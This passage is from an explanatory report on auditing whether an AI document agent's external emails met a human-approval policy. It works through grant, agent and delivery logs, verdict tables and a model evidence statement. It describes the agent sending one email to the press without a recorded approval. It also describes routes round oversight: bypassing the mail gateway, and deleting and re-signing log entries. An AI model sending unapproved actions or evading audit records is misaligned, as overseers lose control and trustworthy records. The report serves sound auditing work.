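The list doesn't include the action's arguments, which for an email are the recipient and the attachment. A log entry could meet the minimum by reading "document agent, for alvarez, send email, allowed, 6 March, 15:40, tx-23". Under Nian and colleagues' rule about missing fields, P-7 would be undecidable from such entries alone, however many there were. The firm's gateway can show which recipient and attachment an email was sent with, but not which ones a person approved. Zhao proposes adding the arguments to the minimum fields.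 Guidance from OWASP, a software security organisation, already asks developers to log them.

Even the most specific grant doesn't show what alvarez understood. For high-risk systems, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to understand a system's limitations and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Zhao notes that a log of confirmations is not evidence of that understanding or awareness. The missing grant for tx-23 also doesn't show that alvarez opposed sending the email, since alvarez may have wanted the press to have the document.

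Approving every email separately might help people understand more, but Zhao argues that it may also invite automation bias, and that an auditor can check a grant for a defined batch just as well. Zhao offers no measurements, but the bias is plausible because someone who faces forty prompts a day will probably read the fortieth less carefully than the first.

### How the verdict changes with the evidence

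| Change to the case | Consequence | Verdict on the March claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | tx-23 violates P-7 | Contradicted |
| The agent never sent tx-23 | tx-31 and the fourth email are still open | Undecidable |
| The grant log may have a gap before tx-23 | The missing part could contain a covering grant | Undecidable |
| The operator deletes the agent log's entry for tx-23 | A person on the shared account could have sent it | Undecidable |
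| The agent never sent tx-23, a valid grant for tx-31 turns up, and an employee proves to have sent the fourth email | Every email that the agent sent has a grant | Supported, if the delivery log is complete |

Without tx-23, no email would be known to have violated P-7, but the claim would still lack support. The auditor would have to match tx-31 to a grant and find out who sent the fourth email. Even then, a finding of "supported" would depend on the agent being unable to bypass the gateway. If the agent could reach an outside mail server directly, another email could have left the firm without appearing in any of the three logs.

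Now suppose that tx-23 stays in the case, but the lost hour of the grant log was on the morning of 6 March, and a grant from that morning would still have been valid at 15:40. The lost hour could have included a grant covering tx-23, so the auditor could no longer call tx-23 a violation. Losing part of the log from after 15:40 would make no difference, because P-7 requires approval before sending. If the server numbers its grants consecutively, the auditor can check for missing numbers. For example, a log that goes from g-5530 to g-5532 has lost an entry.

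A copy of a lost grant might survive outside the server's log. The firm's server issues grants as signed tokens, and the agent's team can't forge the server's signature. The auditor could therefore have verified a token without the log if the agent had kept one that named alvarez, the recipient and the attachment. But Kasselman and colleagues repeat the usual security advice to log an identifier or a hash instead of the full token. That advice is sound while a token is valid, because a thief could use the token. The firm could archive tokens after they expire, but it would have to protect any personal data in them.

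Deleting the entry for tx-23 is the most worrying change. That entry is the evidence that the agent sent the email, because the gateway identifies only an account that other people may use. The operator could delete the entry, rebuild the hash chain and sign it again, and the verdict would improve from "contradicted" to "undecidable". An outside checkpoint from before the deletion would expose it. If the gateway recorded the sending program, the operator would gain nothing from the deletion. Zhao recommends both measures.

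A firm can also improve its verdict by losing the grant log, deliberately or by accident. Zhao leaves open who should bear the uncertainty when a record doesn't settle the question. A client could write into its contract that missing records count against the firm, which would give the firm a reason to keep them. The auditor should still report "undecidable", because holding the firm responsible for a missing record doesn't show whether somebody approved the email.

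### A model evidence statement

Zhao's worksheet for the case has fields for most of what an auditor should publish, but none for the threat model. A complete statement could read as follows.

| Part | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim and scope | Every email with an attachment that the document agent sent outside the firm from 1 to 31 March 2026 met policy P-7, version 3. Emails without attachments and emails from other months are out of scope. |
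| Records and writers | The agent's software wrote the agent log, which the operator supplied. The authorisation server wrote the grant log, which the identity team exported. The mail gateway wrote the delivery log, which the IT department exported. |
| Threat model | The agent and the team that runs it may leave out entries, or rewrite the agent log and sign it again. The auditor trusts the identity team and the IT department to export accurate records. The findings do not hold if these teams colluded or if someone else used alvarez's login. They do not cover emails that bypassed the gateway. |
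| Result | Contradicted. On 6 March the agent sent tx-23 to press@example.net. The grant log is complete for the period in which the server could have issued a covering grant, and it contains none. |
| Count | Of four deliveries from the agent's account, one conforms, one violates P-7 and two are undecidable. |
| Undecided items | For tx-31, the firm lost the grant log for the hour in question, which is a separate record-keeping failure. For the fourth email, no record shows whether the agent or a person sent it. |
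| Not established | Whether alvarez read or understood the confirmation for tx-23, or intended to send the email; who bears legal responsibility; whether anyone approved emails outside the scope. |
| Next steps | Log a correlation identifier for every email. Record the sending program at the gateway, and check the grant there before delivery. Lodge checkpoints of the agent log with an outside party. |

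All three records come from inside the firm. That may be enough for managers who want to know whether the agent's team followed the rules. A client who distrusts the whole firm can still give some weight to this result, because the firm had no obvious reason to invent a violation. If the result were "supported", that client should ask for at least one outside record, such as the grant log of an identity provider that the firm doesn't control.

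The statement gives the verdict on the rewritten claim. The firm should either publish this statement beside its slogan that a person approves every external email, or change the slogan.

### The least evidence for other common claims

Zhao works out the minimum evidence for several other claims that operators make. It is necessary but may not be sufficient.

| Claim | Least evidence | What stays out of reach |
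|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented" | Identifiers in the run record for the model, the tool definitions and each control, all matching the versions in force | Whether the documentation of the model also covers the system's controls |
| "All actions are logged" | Entries with arguments and a correlation identifier, matched in both directions with an independent record that every such action must reach | Whether an action bypassed every recorded path |
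| "The agent follows policy P" | The version of the policy in force, applied to records of actions and approvals | Rules that depend on meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information" |
| "Our logs are tamper-proof" | Signatures and a hash chain checked against the signer's keys and a checkpoint that another party holds, plus a second record to test for omissions | Whether the log is tamper-proof, and events that no second record covers |
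| "Our evaluation shows the agent is safe" | A specific failure in place of "safe", the version tested, results for each data source beside a trivial baseline, and a run that others can repeat | Whether the result carries over to a new deployment |

Signatures and checkpoints make changes detectable but do not prevent them, so no evidence can support the claim "tamper-proof". An operator with good evidence should say "tamper-evident" and specify which changes an auditor would detect.

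Zhao's example for the last row is the claim that an evaluation shows an agent "catches over-privilege", which is much more specific than "safe". Zhao reran the part of CatchBench that scores methods for detecting excess privileges on 1,187 agent configurations. With every software version fixed, the rerun reproduced the output byte for byte. This is good evidence that the benchmark produces the published scores, but no evidence that a high-scoring method will find excess privileges in another company's agent.

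### How to test the method

Nobody has tested the method yet. Zhao proposes a test in which auditors check claims against damaged copies of complete records that contain known violations. The testers would delete fields or whole records and re-sign some of the shortened logs so that the signatures still match. They would count correct verdicts and false findings of contradiction, and measure the time per check.

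For example, if the complete records contained a grant for tx-31 and the testers then deleted the grant log, an auditor who reported a violation would be making a false finding. The test has to score all kinds of answer together, because an auditor who always answered "undecidable" would make no false accusations but would be useless.

The proposed test starts from a written claim, but much of the judgement in the March case went into writing that claim. Zhao decided that approval of a batch counts and that a click in the agent's interface does not. A second experiment could give several auditors the firm's original statement and compare the claims they write. Any who accepted a logged click as approval would find that tx-23 conformed, while the others would find a violation from the same records.
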